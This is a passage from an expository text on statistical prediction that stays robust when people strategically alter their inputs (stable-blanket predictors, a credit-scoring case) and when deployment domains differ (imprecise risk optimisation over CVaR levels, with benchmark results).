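3. the other direct causes of the effects kept in step 2.

Suppose the life insurer predicts true blood pressure from salt intake, self-reported home readings, and the thickness of the heart wall on an ultrasound scan. High blood pressure thickens the wall, and applicants can't fake the scan, so the stable blanket includes salt and wall thickness but leaves out the home readings. If endurance training also thickens the wall, step 3 adds training, because the insurer needs it to interpret the scan.

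Suppose, ignoring training, that wall thickness has an error variance of 2 on the scale of blood pressure and the home reading has an error variance of 1. If applicants under-report their readings by t units, the risks are as follows.

| Predictor | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt only (causal) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Salt and wall thickness (stable blanket) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
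| All three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

Using all the predictors is best if applicants lower their blood pressure readings by less than about 14 millimetres of mercury, and worst if they lower them by much more. Kühne and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a trained follower.

They prove that among predictors that avoid the features excluded in step 2, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment the follower can create. This alone doesn't show that the leader should prefer it to the causal predictor, because the follower may respond differently to each. They also prove that it is at least as good for the leader when the follower either wants to maximise the leader's risk, or wants a high (or low) prediction and gives something up to get it. The insurance applicants are of the second kind.

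For other followers, the stable blanket can do worse than the causal predictor. In one counterexample, the follower chooses between two environments. The stable blanket has risk 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second, and the causal predictor has risk 0.25 and 0.22. Given its own objective, the follower chooses the first environment if the leader uses the stable blanket and the second if the leader uses the causal predictor. The leader's risk is therefore 0.25 with the stable blanket and 0.22 with the causal predictor, although the stable blanket is at least as good in both environments.

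The stable blanket is also minimax among all predictors, including those that use the excluded features, if the follower's interventions can be strong enough. This holds if the follower can replace every effect it controls with pure noise and no other direct effect of the target lies downstream of those effects. The home reading meets both conditions if applicants can report random numbers, because what they report doesn't affect the heart wall.

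A small example shows why the second part matters. The target Y is a fair coin, and the follower controls a switch that can depend on Y. A sensor shows Y correctly when the switch is off and shows the wrong side 10% of the time when it is on. The sensor is downstream of the switch, so the stable blanket excludes it and is left empty. The best prediction without the sensor is 50% every time, with a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that assigns 90% probability to the side the sensor shows has an error of at most 0.09 whatever the follower does. The graph shows that the follower can influence the sensor, but not how small that influence is.

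The experiment on real data used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. The target was a yes-or-no variable made from the first infrared sensor. The follower tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 settings that altered the readings at the third position. It strongly influenced only the predictor that used every variable, which had the highest error when the follower had many settings to choose from. Without using a causal graph, a method that searched for invariant feature sets in three training environments selected the lamp colour and the sensors at the second position. It had the lowest error, tied with the same set chosen by hand, unless the follower had almost no freedom. A leader relying on the device's published graph would have used the lamp colour alone, which was less accurate.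 Because the follower was a program choosing from a list, the experiment provides evidence about the statistics but not about how applicants behave.

Credit scoring shows how real followers respond to a model. In the United States, scores have traditionally counted cards on which the applicant is only an authorised user, so companies began selling places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts for about $1,000 to $2,000. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment, without any change in how they repay. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. But lenders must by law consider accounts that spouses share, and credit records don't show which authorised users are spouses, so FICO kept the accounts in the model and reduced their weight. Ignoring them, the robust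 choice, would have left overall accuracy statistically unchanged but made scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

The main alternative is to retrain after people respond. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining on the data that the last predictor produced leads to a stable predictor, but not necessarily the one with the lowest risk after people respond. Each round also requires outcomes, which a search engine could get within days, while a lender has to wait to see whether loans are repaid.

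### Who chooses, and when

The hospital, the vendor and the ministry want different weights on the cuff, but one engineer usually trains the model for all of them. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* gives the example of an engineer who builds medical software using data from European hospitals, without knowing whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere.

In the blood-pressure example, choosing one weight for all operators leaves some of them with more risk than necessary. Suppose one operator wants the lowest average risk, and another wants the lowest CVaR at level 0.99, the mean risk in the worst 1% of hospitals. The best weight is 0.55 for the first and 0.12 for the second. If the engineer ships 0.55, the second operator's CVaR is 3.2 above its minimum. The compromise that minimises the larger excess is 0.25, which puts each operator 0.32 above the minimum on their own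 criterion.

The method removes this compromise by training a single network that takes the operator's CVaR level λ (0 for the average, 1 for the worst domain) as an extra input, along with the patient's features. The engineer can't train for every λ separately and has no basis for deciding which ones matter most. The algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation, therefore looks for changes that help at every λ. Each training step has three parts:

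1. Find the distribution over λ for which the averaged gradient is shortest.
2. Draw several values of λ from that distribution and average their gradients.
3. Move the network's parameters a small distance against the result.

An example with two levels shows why the shortest mixture of the gradients is useful. If the gradient is (4, 1) for a cautious operator's objective and (−1, 1) for a bolder operator's, their average is (1.5, 1). A small step against this average lowers the first objective but raises the second. The shortest mixture, which gives the first gradient a weight of 0.2, is (0, 1), and a small step against it lowers both objectives. When the shortest mixture is zero, no small step can lower every operator's objective, so training stops.

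The tests measure each method's largest shortfall, over all values of λ, relative to a predictor trained for that λ. In one test, on 250 simulated domains with slopes near 1 or −1, the shortfall was 0.87 for imprecise learning, 6.18 for a predictor trained for the average and 2.01 for one trained for the worst case. On hourly bicycle rentals, with the first year's seasons as training domains and the second year's as test domains, the shortfalls were 0.42, 4.81 and 0.66 respectively. A simpler network that also takes λ as an input, but gives every value of λ equal weight in training, had a shortfall of 0.72 on the rentals, with wide error margins.

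The third test used the coloured digits, with ten training domains. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three test domains. In the first, colour predicts the label perfectly, as it mostly did in training. In the second, colour is useless for predicting the label, and in the third, the relationship between colour and label is exactly reversed.

| Method | As in training | Colour useless | Colour reversed |
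|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| EQRM | 67.8 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Imprecise learning | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The last row makes the method look better than it is. Its 95.8% comes from setting λ to 0, and the other two figures come from setting it near 1. That assumes the operator already knows which kind of domain they are in, whereas the other methods had to use one predictor for all three figures. An operator who set λ wrongly would do much worse, and a doctor outside Europe may know no more than the engineer about how different the local equipment is.

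The method needs extra computation and, like CVaR, is limited when there are few training domains. For the three hospitals with s² of 0.5, 1 and 2, the operator can lower the weight from 0.63 to 0.50 but no further, even for a clinic with much worse cuffs.
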